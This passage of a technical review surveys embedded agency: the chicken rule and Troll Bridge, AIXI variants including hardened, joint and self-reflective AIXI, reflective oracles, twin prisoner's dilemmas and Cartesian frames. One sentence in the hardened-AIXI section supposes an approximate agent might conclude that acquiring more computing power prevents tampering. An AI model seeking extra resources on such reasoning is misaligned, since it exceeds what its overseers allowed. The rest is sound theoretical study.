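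Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem either. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on whether the statements are true. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that spends all its wealth on bets about what would happen under each action. In the five-and-ten problem, such a trader could bet that taking the $10 would turn out badly. If the bet leads the agent to take the $5, the bet's condition, taking the $10, is never met, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

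### Refusing to act on proofs about oneself

One repair is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof of P together with the proof that the $10 is worth $10 would show that the agent won't take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, and P would be false. Step 5 no longer works, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If the agent's logic is consistent, the agent never finds a proof that would trigger the rule.

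Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that the chicken rule creates a new problem. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 points, or stay, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. In the version with probabilities, the agent assigns probability zero to anything it can disprove. If it assigns crossing probability zero, the chicken rule makes it cross, and the troll counts this as a bad reason. Otherwise the agent chooses the option with the higher expected score and stays if there is a tie.

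1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it didn't cross for the score.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and the agent stays where it is.

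If the agent's logic is consistent, the chicken rule would never make it cross, and it could have crossed safely for the score. The agent cannot prove that its logic is consistent, so some doubt is reasonable. But a little doubt should not stop an agent that weighs risks, and this one is certain that crossing would cause an explosion. It would still refuse to cross if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point.

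An observer who knew the agent's program and saw it start to cross would be right to expect an explosion, because only an agent with inconsistent logic would cross. The neighbour who saw the robot carrying an umbrella was right to infer rain in the same way. The agent is wrong to apply the observer's inference to an action it is only considering.

### Forcing the agent to explore

A designer can also make the agent take a random action now and then, so that it learns from experience what each action does. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, it would soon find that the $10 note is worth $10. The agent must not be able to tell when its next action will be random, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

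Exploration shows an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a policy. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee a rare random theft, or might overlook it, so the agent could find stealing profitable whenever it tried it. But if the agent's policy were to steal, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

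Exploration doesn't solve the troll problem either if the troll also counts a random crossing as crossing for a bad reason. An agent that knew crossing was bad would cross only by exploring or because of the chicken rule, and both lead to an explosion, so the same proof works. An exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof. An ordinary reinforcement learner proves nothing about itself, so it can keep crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough.

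*Troll Bridge* presents this as a catch-22, since the chicken rule blocks spurious proofs but also makes the troll's proof possible. It suggests that agents may need a full account of logical counterfactuals, which would cover what follows from an action that the agent's own program rules out, or that the problem may be too hard and agents will remain vulnerable to such reasoning. In the example of the faulty agents, intervention gave the right answer by holding the chance of a fault fixed. On the bridge, the agent would similarly have to hold the consistency of its logic fixed while it considers crossing. But intervention works by removing arrows from a causal graph, and a proof system has only implications, which aren't marked to show whether they describe effects of the action.

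## What happens when one model predicts both actions and percepts?

In Everitt and colleagues' decision problems, the modeller supplies the agent's probabilities for its own actions, such as the 80% chance that an infected agent pets the kitten. An agent in an unfamiliar world would have to learn these probabilities from experience. The most direct approach is to treat its history of actions and percepts as a single sequence and predict the next action the same way as the next percept. Research on this usually starts from AIXI, which predicts only its percepts.

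### AIXI and the anvil

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a theoretical standard for agents with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its environment model is the mixture

ξ(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ), summed over environments ν,

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose program is 10 bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight. After each percept, AIXI multiplies every environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to that percept. It follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under ξ, usually counting later rewards for less.

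The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which no environment assigns a probability. Choosing an action therefore never changes AIXI's beliefs by itself, which protects AIXI from self-delusion.

The same feature causes the anvil problem. Critics have suggested that an AIXI with a robot body might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. Its hypotheses include environments that stop sending percepts, but none contains the computer that runs AIXI, so no event in them can change how AIXI chooses. A designer cannot simply add such a hypothesis, because AIXI is uncomputable and no program can simulate a world with a true AIXI in it.

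Hutter has argued that AIXI would avoid the anvil anyway, since people long believed in immaterial souls and still looked after their bodies. But people also feel pain, and those who can't feel it do injure themselves. A designer could give AIXI a similar warning by attaching low rewards to signals of damage.

### When something changes the agent's actions

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for cleaning a certain room and loses 30 for smashing a pipe there, and radiation turns half of its attempts to clean into smashing the pipe. Entering the room is worth (10 − 30) / 2 = −10 points on average, so the robot should stay outside.

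An ordinary AIXI has a history in which cleaning earned 10 points and smashing lost 30. It plans to clean next time, so it values the room at 10 points and keeps going back. It doesn't treat its past mistakes as evidence about what it will do next.

Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. It ignores the record of its actions and, at every step, goes through its percepts from the beginning to recompute what AIXI would have chosen at each point. In the recomputed history, the robot always chose to clean and lost 30 points half the time, so it learns to stay outside. The recomputed choice serves as an efference copy. If the robot can see its own arm, its percepts also show what it did, and a mismatch with the recomputed choice reveals that something interfered.

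A theorem makes this more precise. Let f be any rule that alters the agent's chosen actions. It may be random and may depend on the history. When f alters its actions, hardened AIXI receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI whose actions are unaltered but whose environment has f built in. The two therefore receive the same reward on average. If the percepts always show what the body did, the visible actions also match.

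Hardened AIXI therefore handles tampering as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its environment, but this doesn't guarantee that it handles tampering well. The theorem also assumes that the agent recomputes its past choices perfectly. A real program could only approximate AIXI, and after an upgrade it might mistake its earlier errors for tampering. It might then conclude that acquiring more computing power prevents tampering, though nobody has shown whether it would.

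The argument that hardened AIXI would avoid the anvil is informal. Engineers would first have to tamper with its computer harmlessly, so that it could learn how physical interference changes its actions. It could then infer that a falling anvil would interfere permanently. Even so, it would represent only the interference with its choices and never the choices themselves as products of the computer.

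### Joint AIXI

A more direct change is to drop the double bar. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines joint AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that generate the whole history, including the agent's actions. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting actions well, just as it does by predicting percepts well. Joint AIXI plans with the resulting conditional probabilities of percepts given actions, so it follows an action-evidential rule.

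Unlike AIXI, Joint AIXI has to predict its own actions as part of the history, and those actions are too complex for any of its hypotheses to compute. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

In the test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. AIXI's mixture learns this whatever the actions are. If the copying environment starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture always gives the true sequence of rewards a total probability of at least 1/1,024, so it can give the correct reward a probability of one half or less at most ten times. Joint prediction of actions and rewards has no such limit. For some sequence of actions, the probability of the correct reward falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, so the total probability of the true sequence of rewards shrinks to zero.

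Updating on actions causes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that has the same hypotheses about whole histories but reweights them only by percepts. This mixture can learn everything that AIXI's can.

Another remedy still updates on actions but normalises the predictions, rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. For example, if the correct reward has probability 0.6, the wrong one 0.01 and no further output 0.39, normalising divides the first two figures by 0.61, which raises the probability of the correct reward to 0.98. With this correction, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. So in the copying game, the original predictor errs by leaving too much probability for the game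 ending, rather than by expecting the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

The failure may also never occur in practice, because Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce the damaging sequence. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody knows whether Joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

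### Reflective oracles

The problem no longer involves an adversary if the agent's hypotheses include its own behaviour. An agent's beliefs have a grain of truth if they give positive weight to the true hypothesis. This is hard to ensure when the true hypothesis has to include the agent's own policy. Adding that policy to the hypotheses changes the agent's beliefs, which can change its best policy, and the new policy may again be missing from the hypotheses.

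In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to resolve this circularity using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

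The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half.

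Reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects, and a program can approximate one ever more closely. An agent that uses an oracle to find its best action is itself a program with an oracle, so it can belong to the class of things it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter consider this kind of AIXI agent an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it can't show how an agent should reason about its own computational limits.

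These oracles are also arbitrary in how they treat programs that never finish. A reflective oracle can divide such a program's missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way. Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which leaves that probability out. It answers questions about the combined prediction of all the programs that can consult it. But all the agents that use it must start from the same prior beliefs. Each agent can also ask only a limited number of questions per action, so it can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

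### Trusting one's own future choices

An agent with a self-model can also use it for planning. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has one mixture over possible environments and another, its self-model, over the policies it might be following. It updates the first only on percepts and the second only on actions. To choose an action, it looks one step ahead and assumes it will then behave as its self-model predicts. As the self-model gradually learns to predict the improved actions, the same one-step lookahead amounts to planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

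Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's. They assumed that Self-AIXI's policy was among its own hypotheses but gave no example where this holds, though reflective oracles can provide one. They also needed a technical condition on how the agent values actions it doesn't usually take, which Wyeth thinks essentially assumes the conclusion.

Wyeth gives an example, suggested by a colleague, of how that condition can fail. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It can swim well, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. Suppose it values reaching the other island at 1, staying at 0.5 and drowning at 0, and thinks there is a 40% chance that it would swim if it jumped. Jumping then has an expected value of 0.4, so it stays. Since it never jumps, it never finds out that it would have swum.

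AIXI would plan both steps and set off. But an agent that assumes it will follow its own plans can't foresee interference with them, and the robot at the disaster site has good reason to doubt that it will carry out its plans. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off between relying on one's future actions and foreseeing interference with them is unavoidable.

Planning a few more steps ahead does not solve the problem in general. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of steps, there are a computable environment and a measure of simplicity for which the agent never settles on the policy that is best by its own beliefs. This refuted a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that their condition holds in all but exotic cases. Agents do converge on such a policy if their planning horizon grows without limit and their beliefs have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty.

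Wyeth's proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines one-step planning with a reflective oracle and a single mixture over whole histories. The agent predicts its later actions instead of assuming it controls them, so it can learn that radiation will scramble them, without recomputing its past. Wyeth has since marked as broken the proposal's theorem that such an agent is nearly optimal in a deterministic environment if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own rule. The proof fails because the agent can undervalue actions it wouldn't take, as the islander undervalues jumping, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

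### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues reached the idea of joint prediction independently, through work on how several learning agents interact. Their embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about universes. A universe λ specifies both how the agent acts and how everything else responds, including any other agents. With h for the history, the agent updates its beliefs twice in each round:

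- After its own action: w(λ | h, a) is proportional to w(λ | h) λ(a | h)
- After the percept: w(λ | h, a, e) is proportional to w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a)

AIXI updates only its beliefs about its environment. Self-AIXI also updates beliefs about its own policy, but it keeps the two sets of beliefs separate, so learning about its policy doesn't change its beliefs about the environment. A prior over universes can link the two. For example, if the prior gives extra weight to universes in which other agents run the same program, the agent's own action is evidence about theirs. If the prior treats policy and environment as independent, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs.

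The separate and joint mixtures may differ less than they seem to. Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, the probabilities they give any history are within a constant factor of each other. Either agent can therefore learn from experience what the other assumes at the start. This constant factor hardly affects long-run predictions, but it can still change how an agent values an action it rarely takes.

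To choose an action, the embedded agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, using the probability of each percept given its action. Meulemans and colleagues say they use this evidential rule because it allows more cooperation and resembles how current foundation models work. Those models also predict actions and observations in one sequence, and they estimate conditional probabilities, not the effects of interventions.

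### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two copies of one AI program each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are symmetric, and the first copy's are as follows:

| | Second copy cooperates | Second copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| First copy cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| First copy defects | 3 | 1 |

A causal agent defects because defecting earns one point more whatever the other copy does. Both copies reason this way, so each earns 1. An evidential agent that knows it is facing a copy expects the copy to make the same choice. It therefore expects to earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both copies cooperate.

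The agent doesn't need to be certain. Let q be its belief that the other player is an exact copy, and let c be the chance that an unrelated player would cooperate. The values are

- Cooperate: 2[q + (1 − q)c]
- Defect: 1 + 2(1 − q)c

The difference is 2q − 1, so the agent cooperates if q is greater than one half, whatever c is.

Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated version in which each agent cares only about the current round. The two agents are identical, but neither knows it. Suppose each starts with q = 0.3. Suppose also that, of the policies an unrelated player might have, half defect in the first round and a quarter defect in both of the first two rounds when the other player does the same.

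| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Belief that the other is a copy | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.46 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.63 | Cooperate |

Copies always choose the same action, while unrelated players do so only some of the time, so even mutual defection is evidence that the other player is a copy. The agents cooperate from the third round on. But this result depends on their initial beliefs. If half the policies in the prior responded to defection by defecting forever, each agent's belief that the other is a copy would never rise above 0.46, and the agents would never cooperate.

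Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high starting belief, q, that the other agent is a copy. A universe with two copies of a program needs only one program for both, so its description is about half as long as that of a universe with two different programs of similar complexity. However, this compares a copy with only one alternative, and the combined weight of the many possible alternatives also matters. They prove that a simplicity prior always links policies with environments, and that some of these links are arbitrarily strong, but this does not prove that the prior makes q large enough for two copies to cooperate.

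### Embedded equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium in this game, because a lone defector would earn 3.

In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response, but the agents don't assume that the other policies would stay the same if their own changed. They share a probability distribution over universes, which reflects how their policies are related, for example through a common origin. When an agent considers an action that it never takes, it uses this distribution to estimate what the others would be doing.

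For the twins, the distribution might give a 99% chance that both cooperate and a 1% chance that both defect. If one twin defects, the other must defect too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2. This remains true as the 1% shrinks towards zero, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. With a distribution that holds the other player's policy fixed, the twins would defect as before. Whether they cooperate therefore depends on the shared distribution, not on the definition of equilibrium.

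A subjective embedded equilibrium is a looser idea. Each agent responds to its own beliefs, which have to be right only about what actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents approach such an equilibrium under these conditions:

- The game repeats forever, every agent sees all the actions, and each knows its own payoffs.
- Each agent's beliefs have a grain of truth, so they give positive weight to the real universe with the agents in it.
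- Each agent's beliefs also have a grain of uncertainty.
- Each agent always takes the best action according to its beliefs.

Then, for any margin of error, there is a time after which the agents' predictions very probably stay within that margin. If all the agents have the same beliefs about universes, their play also comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

When agents observe only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards, a similar theorem holds, but it is much less informative because any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might be convinced that any departure from its policy would be disastrous, so it never tries one and never discovers that it is wrong.

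### Insight or self-delusion?

An embedded Bayesian agent updates on its own choice as it would on somebody else's, and the deluded player in the prize-or-frog game does the same. The player's pick has no link to the prize, but the twins run the same program, so each twin's choice is good evidence about the other's.

The grain of truth gives some protection. Suppose the prize moves at random each round and an expert finds it 90% of the time. An agent starts out 99% sure that it chooses with the expert's knowledge and 1% sure that it is guessing, which is true. Its odds on the expert hypothesis start at 99:1. They are divided by 5 each time it finds a frog and multiplied by 1.8 each time it finds the prize. After five of each, the odds are about 0.6:1, and the agent thinks it is probably guessing. The conditioning model in Ortega and colleagues' slot-machine problem had no hypothesis in which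 it was guessing.

But this protection covers only what actually happens. Suppose an agent with q = 0.63 meets an unrelated program that always cooperates. Both cooperate, and the agent becomes surer that it has met a copy. It earns 2 in each round and believes that defecting would earn 1, but defecting would really earn 3. It never defects, so none of its predictions fails, and its record is the same as it would be with a real copy.

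Meulemans and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent without linked beliefs cooperates because it thinks its environment copies its moves. It behaves like the embedded agent, but they say it is wrong about what causes what.

An agent has to know why it acted to tell whether treating its action as evidence about its opponent is insight or delusion. The same cooperative action could come from a calculation that the opponent also performs, which would make it evidence about the opponent's choice, or from radiation flipping a bit, which would make it evidence only about the radiation.

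This can matter even between real twins. Suppose an agent is certain that it faces a copy and 99.99% sure that their shared program cooperates, but each twin has a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of a glitch that reverses its action. If the agent finds itself defecting, a glitch is about ten times as likely as the program to be the cause, so there is a 91% chance that its twin has cooperated. Defecting is then worth about 2.8, compared with 2 for cooperating. An agent that conditions on the action alone would therefore defect, and so would its twin. A better self-model makes the problem worse, because the program becomes an even less likely explanation for a defection. Wyeth leaves open what happens in general when learning drives the probability of an action close to zero.

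An agent could avoid this mistake by recording what it chose separately from what its body did, as hardened AIXI does. A glitch changes what the body does but not what the agent chose, so choosing to defect would again be evidence that the twin had also chosen to defect, and the agent would expect more reward from cooperating. It would still need evidence that its opponent was a twin, such as the opponent's source code, because a program that always cooperates could produce the same record of mutual cooperation.

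## Can inputs and outputs be derived from what an agent could do?

The agents that predict actions and percepts in one sequence still receive a history in which every symbol is already labeled as an action or a percept. To avoid relying on these labels, Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, starts from the options open to an agent and works out from them what counts as its input and output.

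### Options, surroundings and worlds

A Cartesian frame has three parts:

- A, a set of ways the agent can be.
- E, a set of ways the environment can be.
- A table with a row for each member a of A and a column for each member e of E. The entry a · e is the world that results from the pair.

A row can represent a whole policy and a world can represent a whole history, so the frame doesn't have to include time steps, sensors or motors. Transposing the table swaps the roles of agent and environment, much as exchanging actions and percepts does in the interaction loop.

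A property of the world is a set S of worlds, such as all those in which the robot has its umbrella. Garrabrant defines four relations between an agent and a property:

- **Ensurable:** some row lies entirely inside S.
- **Preventable:** some row lies entirely outside S.
- **Controllable:** S is both ensurable and preventable.
- **Observable:** for any two rows a₀ and a₁, the agent also has a row that gives the same world as a₀ wherever its own result is in S, and the same world as a₁ everywhere else.

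Observing S means being able to follow every policy of the form "if S, do a₀, and otherwise do a₁". Controllable properties replace outputs. They include the distant effects of an agent's actions, so a modeller need not decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

Garrabrant's own example is an umbrella and the weather:

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
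| Don't carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A robot that can't see the weather has only two options, to carry an umbrella or not. It controls whether it has the umbrella but not whether it rains, because either option can result in a rainy world or a sunny one. It observes only the trivial properties, which hold in every world or in none.

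A robot that can see the weather has all four options, so the new input appears in the table as new options. The robot observes rain, since for any two rows the table contains a row that copies one of them in rain and the other in sun. It also gains control over whether umbrella and weather match, because carrying the umbrella only in rain ensures a match and carrying it only in sun prevents one. One could also treat "match" and "mismatch" as the robot's basic outputs, and describe "carry" as the policy of matching in rain and mismatching in sun. Garrabrant deliberately favours neither description.

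### Why no property is both controllable and observable

Suppose the agent observes S, and in some column, row a₀ gives a world outside S and row a₁ gives a world inside S.

1. Because the agent observes S, it has a row a that carries out "if S, do a₀, and otherwise do a₁".
2. If a gives a world inside S in this column, that world must be the one a₀ gives, which is outside S.
3. If a gives a world outside S, that world must be the one a₁ gives, which is inside S.
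4. Both cases are impossible, so there is no such column. An observable property is constant down every column.

If the agent controls S, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, so every column contains a world in S and a world outside it. As long as the table has at least one column, no property can be both controllable and observable.

In the umbrella example, the impossible policy is "if you are carrying it, don't carry it, and if you aren't, carry it". Similarly, no one can show Amanda Askell's contrarian a correct prediction of his choice.

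A fact must be constant down each column to be observable, but that isn't sufficient. For the robot that can't see the weather, rain is constant down each column but still not observable, because the robot lacks the rows it would need.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves a slightly stronger theorem by another route. An agent that observes S is equivalent to two agents, one choosing for worlds inside S and the other for worlds outside it. The robot that sees the weather, for example, splits into a rainy-day robot and a sunny-day robot with two options each, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rows. If an option of the combined agent ensured S, it would have to do so even in the table for worlds outside S. No entry in that table is in S, so the table can have no columns. Likewise, if an option prevented S, the other table could have no columns. The only exception to the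 theorem is therefore an agent that has options but no environment.

Even ensuring a property is incompatible with observing it, unless the property holds in every world in the table.

### Time and detail

Garrabrant sees a hint of time's direction in the theorem, because whatever an agent observes must already be settled when it chooses. But a frame that covers a whole day allows only one moment of choice. Suppose the robot picks red or blue boots before it sees the weather, and decides about the umbrella afterwards. If the worlds record the boots, the robot doesn't observe rain, since it can't follow the policy "red boots if it rains, blue boots if it doesn't", but it does observe rain if the worlds leave the boots out. Whether an agent observes something therefore depends on how much detail the modeller includes in the worlds.

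A modeller can recover the order of events by moving the choice of boots into the environment, an operation called externalizing. The new table has 16 rows and four columns, one column for each combination of boots and weather. The robot now observes both the weather and its boots but no longer controls the boots. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah describes a chess game the same way. Each time a move becomes part of the environment, a player loses control over something and observes something new.

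This also allows for an agent that observes the results of its own actions, as the controller of the cart on a track does after every push. Within a single frame, the controller can't observe where it has put the cart, but it can in the next frame, when the push is no longer its choice.

### Odd verdicts

Suppose a robot could choose the weather as well as the umbrella. Its table would have four rows and one column, so it would control all 14 non-trivial properties of the four worlds and observe none of them. A bystander with no choices has a table with one row and four columns, so it observes all 14 properties and controls none. Yet one would expect an all-powerful agent to be well informed, and a powerless agent might well observe nothing.

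Garrabrant replies that the theory is about choices, so its nearest equivalent to an input is something the agent can make its choice depend on. An agent with a single option can follow every conditional policy, because they all amount to that option. An agent with too much control could always act to make false whatever it was supposed to be observing. The reply is consistent, but it means that an agent can observe something without knowing it. For example, a rock with one option counts as observing the weather on every continent.

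Adding options can also stop an agent from observing something. Suppose the robot that sees the weather gets a cloud-seeding machine, and with it the option of carrying an umbrella and making it rain. The sunny column now contains a rainy world, so the robot no longer observes rain, even though it sees as well as before. It doesn't control rain either, because it can't stop rain that was coming anyway. If the set of worlds also recorded the sky before the seeding, the robot could again have something to observe.

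In another of Garrabrant's examples, a third column represents a meteor that hits the earth before the robot exists, so every row has the same entry in that column. The robot can ensure a property only if the property includes the meteor world, and can prevent it only if the property excludes that world. Control requires being able to do both, so the robot controls nothing. Absurdly, it does observe whether the meteor strikes. Garrabrant suggests two ways around the loss of control. One is to count ensurable properties as outputs, since the robot can still ensure that it has an umbrella if there is no meteor. The other is to assume that there is no meteor, which deletes the column and restores the robot's control.

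One claim about control turned out to be false. Garrabrant had stated that an agent who may choose which of two games to play controls exactly what it would control in one game or the other, and had called the proof trivial. In a comment on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample with two worlds, x and y:

| | Game C, column 1 | Game C, column 2 | Game D, column 1 | Game D, column 2 |
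|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | y | x | x | y |
| Row 2 | x | x | y | y |

A player of C can ensure x but can't prevent it, and a player of D can prevent x but can't ensure it, so neither controls x. Someone who can choose which game to play can do both, and therefore controls x. The claim is usually true of ensuring, because that takes only one row in which x always holds, and the row must come from one game or the other. Control also takes a row in which x never holds, and the two rows can come from different games. Garrabrant deleted the claim, explaining that early versions of the theory had dealt only with ensurable properties. The theorem that separates control from observation doesn't depend on the claim.

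### What a frame takes for granted

The theory assumes that the agent can choose freely among its rows. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), who present the theory for philosophers in *Cartesian Frames*, connect this assumption with Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as something "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". But a deterministic program will pick one row, and its designer may be able to work out which. Shah points out that one therefore can't apply frames directly to deterministic physical laws. Frames describe how a choice looks to the agent making it. The theory does not solve the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent reasons about an option that its own program rules out.

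Garrabrant's next project, finite factored sets, started from fewer assumptions. It aims to model dependencies, such as a chess player's guess about the opponent's reply, without treating belief or agency as a basic notion, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021).

Frames also contain no probabilities, so a meteor with a one-in-a-billion chance of striking removes control as completely as a likely one. Likewise, one missing conditional policy makes a property unobservable. Garrabrant intended the theory to describe what an agent could do, and expected that others might later add utilities and facts about what it actually does. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, a 2024 extension of the theory to many agents, defines a weaker notion, manageability, for properties that an agent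 can ensure with some stated certainty if the other agents behave in particular ways. Numerical measures such as empowerment treat control as a matter of degree.

The most serious gap is that the theory gives no way to determine which frame is right. In Newcomb's problem, the choice of frame determines whether the agent controls what is in the opaque box. Garrabrant and colleagues give the table two rows, for taking one box or both, and two columns, for an opaque box with or without money. The contents are constant down each column, so the agent doesn't control them, as causal decision theorists hold. But a modeller could instead label the columns by whether the predictor is right or wrong. If the predictor is infallible, only the column for a correct prediction remains. Taking one box then ensures that the money is there, and taking both ensures that it isn't, so the agent controls the contents.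 A functional decision theorist might prefer this table. Both tables satisfy the definition of a frame, so a modeller has to settle the dispute between the decision theories before choosing one. If the predictor could fail even once in a billion games, the column for a wrong prediction would return and the agent would no longer control the contents.

What an agent controls also depends on where the boundary is drawn. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob each have a switch, and a button goes down if either of them presses theirs. A frame that treats the pair as the agent has two rows and one column, and the pair controls the button. In Alice's own frame, Bob is part of the environment. She can ensure that the button goes down but can't prevent it, so she doesn't control it, and neither does Bob in his. Shah also builds a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and says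 that nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent. The mathematics works just as well for the atmosphere, so the reason not to model it as an agent has to come from outside the mathematics.

### Agents that draw their own boundary

One candidate is biology. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for being an agent:

- **Individuality:** the system itself creates the distinction between itself and its surroundings.
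- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** it regulates this activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

They test the conditions on five cases, and only the bacterium meets all three.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell |
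| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is the hardest of the three to define. If the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, a gliding bird hardly acts, because the wind does most of the work. If it is whichever side has the greater statistical influence on what follows, then somebody who dives off a cliff is almost indistinguishable from somebody who falls, since gravity and air dominate both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for changes that the system makes to the interaction itself:

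dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The equations for S and E have the same form, so they don't distinguish the agent from its environment. The equation for Δp does, because in it the system changes some of those conditions for some period T. The diver does this by using muscles to leave the ground and begin a free fall, and is then as passive as the person who slipped. An agent makes such changes systematically and repeatedly, though not at every moment.

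The argument for individuality is a regress. If a system is an agent only because an observer has drawn a line around it, the observer must also be an agent, which requires another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some systems must distinguish themselves from their surroundings. They therefore define an agent as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also adjust its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help to keep it going. A living cell meets this definition because its chemistry maintains its membrane, its membrane holds its chemistry together, and what is good or bad for the cell follows from what would make it fall apart.

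On this account, most robots are not agents in the strict sense. A robot's parts stay together because someone bolted them together, and its designer decides what counts as success. But the definition doesn't require life. The processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits, so an artificial system could qualify if its own activity kept it in existence.

The regress is a problem for explaining how agents came to exist at all, but it doesn't stop an engineer from drawing a boundary around a robot, since nobody has to have drawn one around the engineer first. The dependence test also doesn't always produce a single boundary. Bees and flowers depend on each other, so a strict reading of the test puts both into one network.

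### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues adopt these conditions but split normativity into two, having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it. They argue that each of the resulting four conditions depends on a prior choice. A reference frame, in their sense, consists of these four choices: a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a standard for what counts as adapting.

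For goals, the argument is that every system with outputs behaves as if it were pursuing one. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees succeeds at setting 20 degrees, and a rock on a slope succeeds at rolling down. Any behaviour is optimal for an agent whose reward is always zero. So an observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, asks whether describing the system as having a goal helps to explain it.

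Whether an agent is adaptive similarly depends on what counts as adapting. The umbrella robot has a fixed policy, so it is adaptive if changing its output is enough, but not if it must change its policy.

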